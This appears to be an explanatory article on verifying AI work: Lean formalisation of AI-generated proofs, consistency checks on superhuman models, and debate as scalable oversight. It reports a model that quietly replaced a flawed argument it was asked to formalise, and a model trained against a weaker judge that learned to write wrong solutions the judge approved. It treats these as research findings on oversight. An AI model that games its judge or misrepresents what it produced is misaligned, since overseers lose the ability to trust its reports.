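*The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimates that formalising the proof by hand would have taken 132,800 person-hours, or about 66 years of full-time work for one person. Even if the estimate is several times too high, it helps explain why mathematicians rarely formalised new research before AI systems could do it.

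OpenAI's *NavierStokesAndEuler*, the public collection of the Lean files, says that anyone with the right software can repeat the check with two commands. It describes the main formal theorem, which is statement C, as follows: for every positive viscosity, there are smooth starting conditions and a smooth force for which no smooth solution with bounded energy lasts for all time. A reader can accept this without following 166 pages, but has to confirm that the Lean definitions of "smooth", "force" and "solution" match those in the prize description. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* notes that people still have to do this part.

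Fefferman told the magazine he was "thrilled that the problem was solved" and gave much of the credit to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, two mathematicians in Spain whose method underlies the proof. Scientific American reported that the problem is solved as written, but that many experts imagine it without an outside force, and some may regard the solution as a loophole. Statements A and B, which have no outside force, could still be true. No formal check can settle this disagreement, because it is about which statement the problem should have contained.

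OpenAI says it does not intend to claim the prize. According to The Dreamers, a website, the Clay Institute considers a solution only after it has been published, at least two years have passed and mathematicians have generally accepted it.

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, used Lean to decide what to release. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog about theoretical computer science, reports that they published three related results with Lean-verified proofs on the eve of OpenAI's announcement. They held back a fourth, on a modified version of the Navier–Stokes equations, because its verification was not finished.

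### When the Lean proof differs from the written proof

Lean can verify a theorem even when the proof in the accompanying paper is wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, using the cubic from the Lean example above. They wrote a wrong proof, which factors x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and asserts that both factors are nonnegative. Both claims are false, since at x = 0 the cubic equals 1 but the factorisation equals −1, and x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. They asked GPT-6 Astra to write this argument in Lean. The model instead returned a valid proof using the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and Lean accepted it.

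The model had proved the theorem but had not translated the written argument. Someone who saw only the two documents and knew that the formal proof had passed Lean's check might have concluded that the written proof was right.

Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes files. One concerns an estimate for functions on a torus, which is a square whose opposite edges are joined. Take a smooth function F with an average of zero. OpenAI's argument needs the function φ, also with an average of zero, that solves Nφ = F, where

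N = (√2 − 1) ∂/∂y₁ + ∂/∂y₂

measures the rate of change in one fixed direction. The estimate limits the size of φ and its derivatives in terms of F and its derivatives. In the paper, the first m + 4 derivatives of F are enough to control the first m derivatives of φ. The closest Lean theorem needs the first m + 5.

The Lean proof requires the extra derivative because it uses a different infinite series. F is a sum of waves, each with a frequency k given by two whole numbers. If the first m + 4 derivatives of F are bounded, the wave with frequency k has size at most about 1/(1 + |k|)^(m+4). Solving for φ can multiply this by about 1 + |k|, and taking m derivatives can multiply it by (1 + |k|)^m, which leaves 1/(1 + |k|)³. The sum of these terms over all pairs of whole numbers is finite, so four derivatives beyond m suffice. The Lean proof uses a series with a fourth power instead of a third,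 so it requires five.

The Lean estimate is weaker because it assumes more about F. The final theorem is unaffected, since F is smooth and so has all the derivatives needed. Lean has not checked the estimate in the paper, but the mismatch is no reason to doubt it, because the series with the third power does converge. In another part of the proof, the paper and the Lean version differ in both the bound and the method of proving it.

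Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be true, but they object to treating the code as verification of OpenAI's written proof. They say that the written proof needs the same peer review as any other, because its intermediate results could be wrong even though its conclusion is right. They explicitly make no claim about whether the written proof is correct.

Mismatches between a formal proof and the original argument are a natural result of how AI systems formalise proofs. The system writes a Lean proof, Lean reports errors, and the system revises until there are none. Nothing in this process rewards the system for staying close to the original argument. If that argument contains a mistake, the system can finish only by departing from the argument.

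This is harmless to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, and even useful, since the system repairs errors along the way. It matters more to mathematicians who want to learn the method or use an intermediate estimate in their own work. They need to know which claims Lean has checked, and a paper could mark each one.

### The limits of faithful translation

Bastounis and colleagues also prove that no program can translate every mathematical text faithfully. Their argument uses a definition that may or may not make sense. Take a polynomial p with whole-number coefficients in the variables n, x₁, …, x_k, and let n* be the smallest natural number n for which

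p(n, x₁, …, x_k) = 0

has no solution in natural numbers. Now define r = 1/(n* + 1) and claim that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The claim is simple algebra if n* exists. If the equation has a solution for every n, then n* does not exist, r is undefined, and there is no claim to translate.

For example, let p = x₁ + x₂ − n. For every n, x₁ = n and x₂ = 0 is a solution, so n* does not exist. A careless translation into Lean still compiles. The standard Lean function for "the smallest number in this set" returns 0 if the set is empty, so Lean sets n* to 0 and r to 1, and confirms that (1 + 1)² = 1 + 2 + 1. The proof is valid, but it is about a number the original text never defined.

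A faithful translator would have to translate the text when n* exists and refuse when it does not. The theorem shows that with nine or more variables x₁, …, x_k, no program can make this decision correctly for every polynomial, even with a device that solves the halting problem, the unsolvable task of deciding whether any given program will ever stop. Such a device could determine whether the equation has a solution for a single value of n. But n* could be any natural number, so if it does not exist, the program would test values forever. The task gets harder without limit as definitions add more alternating layers of "for every" and "there is". This is why Bastounis and colleagues call faithful translation "harder than any computational problem".

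The theorem applies only to a translator that always gives an answer, is never wrong, and handles every text in an infinite family. It does not cover a translator that may answer "I don't know", or one that handles only texts whose authors have proved that the objects they define exist. Mathematicians normally expect such a proof. People checking a translation would face the same obstacle as a program, so the theorem is no reason to prefer one to the other. It also does not explain the Navier–Stokes mismatch, since comparing m + 4 with m + 5 is easy once someone has found the two estimates.

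Practical experience is a better guide to how often translations go wrong. In spring 2026, Meta announced that its system had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, producing about 500,000 lines of code. Meta claimed to have formalised 56% of the target statements in one book, but Jack McCarthy, one of several Lean users quoted by Bastounis and colleagues, could not find one without a fatal error. Other AI systems had done most of the checking that the translations were faithful.

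This failure was more serious than the Navier–Stokes mismatches, because the theorem statements themselves were wrong. The volume of code also makes such errors harder to find. Anthropic's formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which Bastounis and colleagues mention, runs to 13 million lines. Most of those lines are proof steps that nobody needs to read, but a reader does need to examine every definition the final statement depends on.

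### Checking the Yang–Mills theorem

In the next major case, a committee found a weakness in the formal statement. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe electromagnetism and the two nuclear forces. Its predictions match experiments very closely, but nobody had proved that a mathematically exact version of the theory exists in four dimensions. The Millennium Prize Problem asks for this proof and for a proof that the theory has a "mass gap", which rules out massless particles.

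On 26 October 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved the existence of quantum Yang-Mills theory. Five physicists and mathematicians, chaired by the Nobel laureate David Gross, agreed to check the proof. In their statement of 3 November, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), they explained that they were comparing the definitions and problem statements in Lean with the standard ones, and the formal proof with the informal version.

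On 10 November the committee said it was satisfied, according to an Economist article carried by Mint. The Lean code was about a million lines long and the written proof was 1,147 pages, which the committee did not claim to understand fully. The proof builds on work from the 1980s by Tadeusz Balaban, a mathematical physicist at Rutgers University.

Douglas and colleagues report that the formal theorem OpenAI first offered was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory it constructed is Yang–Mills theory, a problem the committee described in a statement of 25 November. A theorem that an object with certain properties exists can be too weak if a simpler object also has those properties. For example, if the theorem requires only a theory with certain symmetries, a theory in which particles never interact might satisfy it. The committee devised stronger tests, which OpenAI's submission passed.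 The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction rests.

The kernel had accepted a theorem that did not fully support the announcement, and experts had to notice the gap. They could do this without following the whole proof because they were examining its conclusion. After setting stronger tests, they could also establish more than OpenAI had originally offered to show.

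Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, objects that the theorem still does not solve the existence half of the prize problem. Mathematicians often try to build such a theory by replacing continuous space with a grid and making the grid finer. Because the quantities calculated on these grids stay within bounds, a compactness argument shows that some sequence of ever finer grids approaches a limit. It does not show that every sequence approaches the same limit, or what the limit is like. For example, the numbers 1, −1, 1, −1, … stay within bounds, but taking every other number gives a limit of 1 or −1, depending on where one starts.

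The official problem description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, excludes existence proofs of this weak kind unless the solver also uses other means to establish properties of the limit, such as the mass gap and the axioms of quantum field theory. Woit says that OpenAI's proof is exactly the excluded kind and that OpenAI has not separately established the mass gap or anything comparable.

The committee did not answer this objection in its statement of 25 November. Jaffe is a member, which suggests that the committee knew about the exclusion. The stronger tests may also establish some properties of the limit, but the committee did not specify which ones, or whether they are enough for the prize. Witten told the Economist that the proof is a "very important milestone", though he did not address Woit's point there. He expects the mass gap to remain out of reach for a long time.

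Woit objects to the description of the result as half of a prize solution, not to the validity of the formal proof. It is up to OpenAI to show that the theorem meets the published conditions. OpenAI's announcement also made larger claims, about the theory of the strong nuclear force and about "completions" of the Standard Model of particle physics. The committee released the remaining material on 25 November, after a dispute over withholding it, and marked each item as unassessed.

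### The 722 manuscripts

Most of OpenAI's new mathematics has had much less checking. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced a large collection of results from the model that had produced the Navier–Stokes proof. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which OpenAI gave the model roughly 4,000 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

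About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to repository figures in Infobae's late November article *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If each family has one main result, that is roughly 156 results. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that an OpenAI representative had earlier said about half the results were released without full verification. The formalised share may rise, since OpenAI has promised to add more formalisations.

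OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts a day after releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. OpenAI also revised 14 more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying assumptions, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*. OpenAI says an internal audit found the sign error, whereas Infobae, citing Scientific American, credits outside experts.

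A sign error is the kind of mistake Lean catches. If someone had tried to formalise the faulty argument step by step, the kernel would have rejected it, and the two dependent manuscripts could not have used its conclusion.

Nobody has checked all 722 results, so the three withdrawals do not establish an error rate of 0.4%. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without Lean proofs.

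The number of problems attempted is a reason to share that concern. Suppose the model had solved 300 of the 4,000 problems and produced a wrong proof for each of the other 3,700. If an informal check had let through just 2% of the wrong proofs, 74 of the 374 published proofs, or about one in five, would have been wrong. These numbers are invented, and a model can also admit that it has failed, but even a good informal check can miss many errors when the system makes thousands of attempts. Lean avoids this problem because its kernel rejects invalid proofs however many the system submits.

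Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). This would have taken the company little effort and shown readers which results deserved their attention. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London and a prominent user of Lean, looked at thirty manuscripts connected with his field. Seven seemed relevant to him, and only one of those had a Lean proof.

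The written versions are often little help for checking the rest. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), the mathematician Melissa Lee describes a senior colleague who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. She also asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the high-profile results, and its response described the work as "a serious hallucination". A model's assessment of a proof is weak evidence, and a Lean proof of the right statement would override it.

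Formalising the remaining results would remove most of the doubt about their proofs, but someone would still have to compare each formal statement with the problem it is supposed to solve. The Yang–Mills committee spent about two weeks doing this for one unusually difficult theorem. Most of the statements in the October collection are probably easier to check, but there are already well over a hundred of them, in fields where only a few people may know exactly what the open problem is.

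## Testing for contradictions

Most answers outside mathematics come without a proof, but evaluators can still run a consistency check, which tests whether a system's answers to related questions can all be true. If a program calls a scan healthy and an identical copy of it diseased, at least one answer is wrong, and an evaluator can see this without knowing anything about the patient.

Software testers faced this problem decades ago. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) discusses programs whose correct output nobody knows, often because the program was written to find it. One remedy is to write a second program for the same task and compare the outputs, but this misses any mistake the two programs share. Metamorphic testing, which researchers in Hong Kong introduced in 1998, instead compares one program's outputs on related inputs. A tester may not know the sine of 37.2°, but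 it must equal the sine of 142.8°. If a program returns clearly different values for the two, it has a bug. A program that returned 0 for every angle would pass this test, so testers use several such relations.

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to systems that may be better than any human judge. The evaluator chooses a relation P between inputs that guarantees some relation Q between the correct answers. A model f is consistent if, for all inputs,

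P(x₁, x₂, …) ⟹ Q(f(x₁), f(x₂), …).

The evaluator then generates many sets of inputs that satisfy P and counts how often the model's answers violate Q. For example, a football team must survive the group stage to win the World Cup, so a model that gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving the group stage.

The count also gives a minimum error rate. Each contradictory pair contains at least one wrong answer, so if 10% of non-overlapping pairs are contradictory, at least 5% of the answers are wrong.

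### Equivalent chess positions

Chess suits this method because programs play far better than people, yet a beginner can see that two positions are equivalent. Fluri and colleagues tested four relations on Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman program that scores each position from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win). Rotating or reflecting the board does not change a position's value when there are no pawns and no castling. Swapping the two sides' pieces does not change it either, if the players swap too. A forced move, the only legal one, cannot change the value, and the program's own recommended move should barely change it.

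| Check | Positions | Scores differ by more than 0.05 | Scores differ by more than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotating or reflecting the board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.09% |
| Playing the recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.03% |
| Playing a forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.01% |
| Swapping the two sides | 400,000 | 0.4% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but some were serious. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because the move let White force checkmate. Random sampling finds such cases slowly. A genetic algorithm, which keeps altering the positions that produce the biggest differences, found up to nine times as many large failures.

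A chess program's score is an estimate that depends on how far ahead it searches, so a violation may only mean that the search stopped early. In *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines*, Martin, Khelladi and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study that had found many violations in Stockfish, another superhuman program, when it searched only ten half-moves ahead. With deeper searches and realistic positions, Stockfish was much more consistent, and they concluded that metamorphic testing was not yet effective for finding its faults. Leela's failures still count because they occurred at a setting strong enough for superhuman play, and searching eight times as many positions only reduced them by a factor of 3 to 6.6. Since results can depend on search depth, an evaluator needs to test a program at the settings people will use.

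General-purpose language models do far worse. *Beyond Accuracy* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2025) tested six of them, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 500 positions without pawns and on the same positions rotated by 180°. The most consistent model scored the two versions within three pawns of each other in only 10.6% of pairs. The models often declared the rotated position illegal. Averaging the differences only over pairs in which both positions received an ordinary score would have hidden most of these failures, because one model had only 32 such pairs out of 500. All six models have since been superseded.

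### Forecasts and bail decisions

Fluri and colleagues also put 380 forecasting questions, in 1,220 variants, to GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. They scored each violation from 0 to 1 and counted those above 0.2 as strong. For an event and its negation, the score is the gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1.

| Check | GPT-3.5-turbo, strong violations | GPT-4, strong violations |
|---|---|---|
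| An event and its negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| The same question in different words | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Quantities that can only rise or only fall, such as a sprint record | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

Bayes' rule requires P(A | B) × P(B) = P(B | A) × P(A), because each side equals the probability that A and B both happen. GPT-4 improved little on this check, the most complex of the four. Randomness explained only a small part of the results. When the researchers asked the same question four times in identical words, they found less than a fifth as many strong violations as with paraphrases.

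Telling GPT-4 to write down the opposite of each question and answer both together reduced one kind of contradiction but did not make the model more consistent in general. Strong negation violations fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but paraphrasing violations rose from 12.5% to 17.3%.

In the legal experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 suspects from a real dataset. The researchers made ten altered versions of each suspect's criminal record, some better and some worse. For 78 suspects (5%), the model denied bail on the original record but granted it on a worse one. Few people would defend a rule under which an extra crime helps the suspect, even if they disagree about who should get bail. The low rate is only weak evidence that the other decisions are sound, because a model that denied bail to everyone would have no violations.

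A second legal model predicted whether a case involved a human rights violation. When the researchers paraphrased the fact it weighted most heavily, half of its "no violation" predictions changed to "violation". These models are now old, and later work has focused on forecasting.

### Betting against a forecaster

Evaluators can measure different kinds of contradictions in a common unit, the money a system would be certain to lose by betting on its forecasts. Suppose a system gives a probability of 0.60 to an event and 0.55 to its negation. If it bets on these forecasts, it will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if the event happens and 55 cents for one worth $1 if it doesn't. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.15 and pays out $1 either way, so the system is certain to lose 15 cents. If the two probabilities had added to 0.90, the other person would have bought both tickets and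 gained 10 cents.

A Dutch book is a set of bets that wins whatever happens. The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1937 that one exists exactly when no probability distribution fits all the forecasts.

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, built ten checks on this principle. Their measure, V, is the profit that a trader could guarantee against an automated market whose rewards are logarithmic. For an event with forecast p and its negation with forecast q,

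V = −2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

For 0.60 and 0.55, V is about 0.023. Because V uses logarithms, an error of the same size raises it more when the probabilities are near 0 and 1. The pairs (0.50, 0.60) and (0.89, 0.01) both have sums that are off from 1 by 0.10, but their V scores are 0.010 and 0.057. Paleka and colleagues counted a score of 0.01 or more as a failure. By that standard, o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models of its day, failed 58% of the negation checks on questions from forecasting websites.

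### How well inconsistency predicts forecast error

The outcomes of these questions were already known, so Paleka and colleagues could also calculate each forecaster's Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better. The researchers correlated these scores with V across the forecasters, which were language models with different prompts.

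| Check | Correlation, website questions | Correlation, news questions |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| An event and its negation | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| All ten checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 |

Much of the link in the combined result probably arises because better models are better at most things. The models' error rates on a general-knowledge exam also correlated with the same Brier scores, at 0.55 and 0.38. The conditional-probability check did well on both sets of questions, which is encouraging, but chance may have contributed, because its correlation was the highest of ten checks on one set and there were few forecasters.

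In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) found a closer link in 15 newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. For each of 100 combinations of stock and date, they asked each model 14 separate questions about the stock's return on the next trading day. They then calculated the largest profit a bettor could guarantee from all 14 answers, rather than testing one rule at a time.

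In one case, a model gave a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to one or the other. The first two should add up to the third, but they add up to only 0.7833. If the model traded $1 tickets on these events at prices matching its probabilities, a bettor could buy one on each of the first two, sell the model one on the third, and gain about 3.3 cents whatever happened, or about 1.1 cents per dollar of tickets.

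On the same scale, the average profit ranged from about 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Ranking the models by consistency and by Brier score gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.91. But these results come from one narrow task, and some models may have learned the stock returns during training, which could have affected their accuracy.

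GPT-OSS-120B became less consistent when the person asking mentioned having had coffee or said their phone battery was at 70%, and some irrelevant remarks increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold. When the researchers put all 14 questions in one prompt, the contradictions almost disappeared. An evaluator should therefore ask related questions in separate sessions if people will use the system that way.

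Because the checks don't require outcomes, researchers can use them to compare forecasters on events years away. Paleka and colleagues published 3,000 checks on questions that will resolve by 2028. A correlation across forecasters can help someone choose between two systems, but it doesn't show which of their forecasts are wrong.

### Repairing contradictions

Correcting a contradiction requires some idea of which answer is wrong. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system that gives a candidate a 0.40 chance of winning by at least 1% of the vote and a 0.50 chance of winning by at least 5%. The smallest repair sets both to 0.45. If the true probabilities are 0.50 and 0.40, both forecasts improve. If they are 0.40 and 0.30, the repair makes the first forecast wrong when it had been right. The total squared error still falls, from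 0.04 to 0.025, but someone who asked only the first question gets a worse answer.

Yuan and colleagues tested several ways of repairing contradictions in forecasts made by GPT-5.1 with web search. The probabilities it gave for an event and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by about 0.2 (root mean square). For each question, another model wrote several logically related questions, and GPT-5.1 answered each separately and gave its reasons. The researchers then trained a smaller model to read all the answers and reasons and revise the forecasts, rewarding accuracy and penalising contradictions and large changes.

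| Repair | Change in Brier score | Change in violations of rules about totals of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model | −9.3% | −86% |
| The same model, trained without the penalty for contradictions | −9.7% | −52% |
| Smallest change that removes every contradiction | −2.8% | −100% |
| Asking GPT-5.1 to make its forecasts consistent | +4.0% | −100% |

The last repair removed every contradiction but made the forecasts less accurate. The penalty for contradictions made the trained model more consistent but had no clear effect on its accuracy. The related questions may not have mattered much for accuracy either, since a version that instead read ten answers to the same question improved the Brier score by 8.9%. Without the written reasons, the improvement was only 2.7%. Most of the gain in accuracy therefore seems to come from training on outcomes and reading the reasons, and little from enforcing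 logical consistency.

Paleka and colleagues had found a similar result with an older model. When they adjusted its forecasts to satisfy chosen checks, it did better on those checks but did not reliably improve on other checks or become more accurate.

However, training for accuracy can improve consistency. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) describes a small model trained to forecast events, with no reward for consistency. On the checks by Paleka and colleagues, its violations fell by 67% where one event implies another and by 75% for joint events, but rose for negation. *Revealed Rationality* (2026), an earlier paper by Andrews, proposes directly penalizing incoherent probabilities during training, which doesn't require knowing how events turned out. The results of Yuan and colleagues suggest that developers who use such a penalty should measure accuracy separately.

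### What a passed test shows

A contradiction proves that at least one answer is wrong only if the expected relation between the answers holds. For example, reversing a photograph of a mole left to right should not change its diagnosis, but reversing a chest X-ray puts the heart on the wrong side, which is a rare condition. A program that gave different answers for the original and reversed X-rays could be right both times. Paraphrasing a question carries a similar risk, because a small change of wording can change what is being asked.

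A passed test is much weaker evidence than a failed one. Even if thousands of randomly chosen pairs contain no contradictions, the system could still have any level of accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar point out that a forecaster who is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150% is perfectly consistent. A dental program could give the same answer for an X-ray and a slightly brighter copy, yet miss a lesion in both because neither image shows it. Consistency checks need no expert answer key and so cannot inherit its errors, but they miss any mistake that the system makes every time.

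A pass means even less if the developer trained the system on the same checks. A forecaster that answers 50% to every question satisfies seven of the ten checks, including negation and paraphrasing, that Paleka and colleagues propose. Satisfying all ten without a good model of the world is harder. Paleka and colleagues suggest having another program search for questions on which the forecaster is likely to contradict itself. An evaluator can also keep some checks secret from the developer.

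Contradictions can also help an evaluator decide where to spend money on better evidence. If a program changes its diagnosis when someone rewords a patient's notes, that patient is a good candidate for a biopsy or a specialist's opinion. The evaluator should also collect this evidence for a random sample of the other cases, as when re-examining disagreements with an answer key.

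## Judging with the help of critics and other AI systems

A judge who cannot assess a whole answer may still be able to assess one disputed step in it. Someone who could not check a 200-page safety analysis can check a single sum once a critic points to it. If a system knows more than the people judging it, though, they may not be able to find the doubtful step themselves. Researchers have therefore proposed using other AI systems, or a second copy of the same system, as critics.

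### How debate works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a game for training AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly:

1. Two AI systems receive the same question.
2. Each states an answer.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.
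5. One system's gain is the other's loss, so training rewards each for exposing the other's mistakes.

Suppose two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debaters follow one line of argument until it reaches something the judge can settle, so the judge never hears every argument about both places.

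A larger example shows how much work this can save. A health ministry wants to know how many people had a certain operation last year. The country has three regions, each with three districts, each with three towns, each with three hospitals, which makes 3⁴ = 81 hospitals. Alice claims that the total is 48,600, and Bob says it is lower. Alice then has to give a figure for each region, and the judge checks that the three figures add up to 48,600. If the total is too high, at least one regional figure must be too high as well, and Bob names it. Alice splits that figure into three districts, and they continue in the same way:

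| Level | Figure Bob disputes | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| Region | 17,100 | Adds three regional figures |
| District | 6,300 | Adds three district figures |
| Town | 2,400 | Adds three town figures |
| Hospital | 900 | Adds three hospital figures, then counts one hospital's records |

If the records show 600 operations, Bob wins. The judge has done four additions and one count, and has seen 12 of the 120 figures below the national total. A judge who picked one hospital at random would have a 1 in 81 chance of finding a single false entry. If Alice's figures are all true, every path Bob can choose ends at a correct hospital record, and he loses.

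In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) prove that a judge needs to read at most log₂ s + 3 bits of a debate about a yes/no calculation with s elementary logical operations. For a calculation with a million operations, one debater, Alice, writes down the result of every operation, and the other, Bob, points to one that does not follow from its inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes 20 bits, plus the disputed result and its two inputs, for a total of 23 bits. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misjudges the disputed operation.

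The central assumption of debate, in the words of Irving and colleagues, is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They treat this as an empirical question and ran a small experiment with handwritten digits. A program that saw only six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits, but 88.9% when two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not lie about a pixel's colour, whereas debaters who argue in ordinary language have more ways to deceive.

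### Weaker AI judges and stronger models

Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one system argues for an answer unopposed. In earlier experiments, debate helped most when the debaters could read a passage the judge could not see. Its advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage too, which suggests that the debaters were often supplying missing information rather than improving the judge's reasoning.

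Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, let the judge see everything. A stronger model proposed a solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for it, and a weaker model judged whether it was right. In the debate version, the stronger model also played a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution. The researchers scored judges on macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for recognising right and wrong solutions. They also reviewed transcripts to see how often judges that reached the right verdict had done their own checking.

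| Stronger model and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge did its own checking: consultancy, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points | 100%, 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points | 88%, 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 points | 99%, 98% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-OSS-20B | Programming | +1.4 points (could be chance) | 82%, 31% |
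| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 points (could be chance) | 67%, 53% |

Elasky and colleagues attribute the difference to two conditions. The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge has to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it. Both conditions held in the three successful pairings and failed in the other two. The explanation is still a hypothesis because it rests on only five pairings. The larger Qwen pairing's gain also fell to 7.3 points under a simpler prompt.

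In the pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges approved fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and judges rejected about as many right ones as before. Almost all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. Removing the later rebuttals changed at most 6% of verdicts in those pairings, so a single independent critique would have been nearly as good and used less computation.

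Weaker judges may do better with collaboration than with debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) has two systems work through their disagreement together instead of competing. The weakest judge did 6.3% better than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse.

Some reported gains may come from faulty record-keeping. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), pairing a very small AI judge with a much stronger one appeared to raise accuracy by as much as 32 percentage points. But when the software could not read a verdict, it substituted a default answer or the previous verdict. It did not save the original responses, so nobody can tell how much of the gain was real without running the experiment again.

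### People as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested debate on 507 people and several AI models. The questions covered ten little-known scientific and technical developments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about their topic. Each participant chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and then chose again.

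Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. It fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy, in which people could question a single model that might be defending the false statement. The comparison is weakened by the debate group's starting score, which was well below the 50% expected from guessing. The percentages are consistent with about 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group. With groups that small, the difference between the two final scores could easily be due to chance, and so could the debate group's lead over guessing.

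Pooling people's judgements worked better. When the researchers combined several judges' answers by vote, accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% with votes weighted by confidence. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Judges were right 75% of the time when they rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, but only 28% of judgements met that threshold.

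The AI judges' results were mixed. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o barely changed, and Claude Sonnet 4 dropped from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that could be chance. Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most of these models already knew the answers, so they had less to gain than people did. When instructed to hold true or false beliefs, the larger models started at about 50%, and two of them then clearly improved, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 10 points and GPT-4o by 7. The paper's title therefore draws too sharp a contrast. Also, a model told to hold a belief may not respond to evidence as a mistaken person does.

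### Training against a judge

Training a system on a judge's verdicts can make the judge less reliable, because the system is rewarded for whatever the judge approves. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using only the verdicts of a weaker, unchanging AI judge. Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct answers fell, because the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted.

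When the same model also learned to act as a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the true answers. The gain over training without a critic was small, but accuracy also held up as training continued. This matters for questions without known answers, because developers cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

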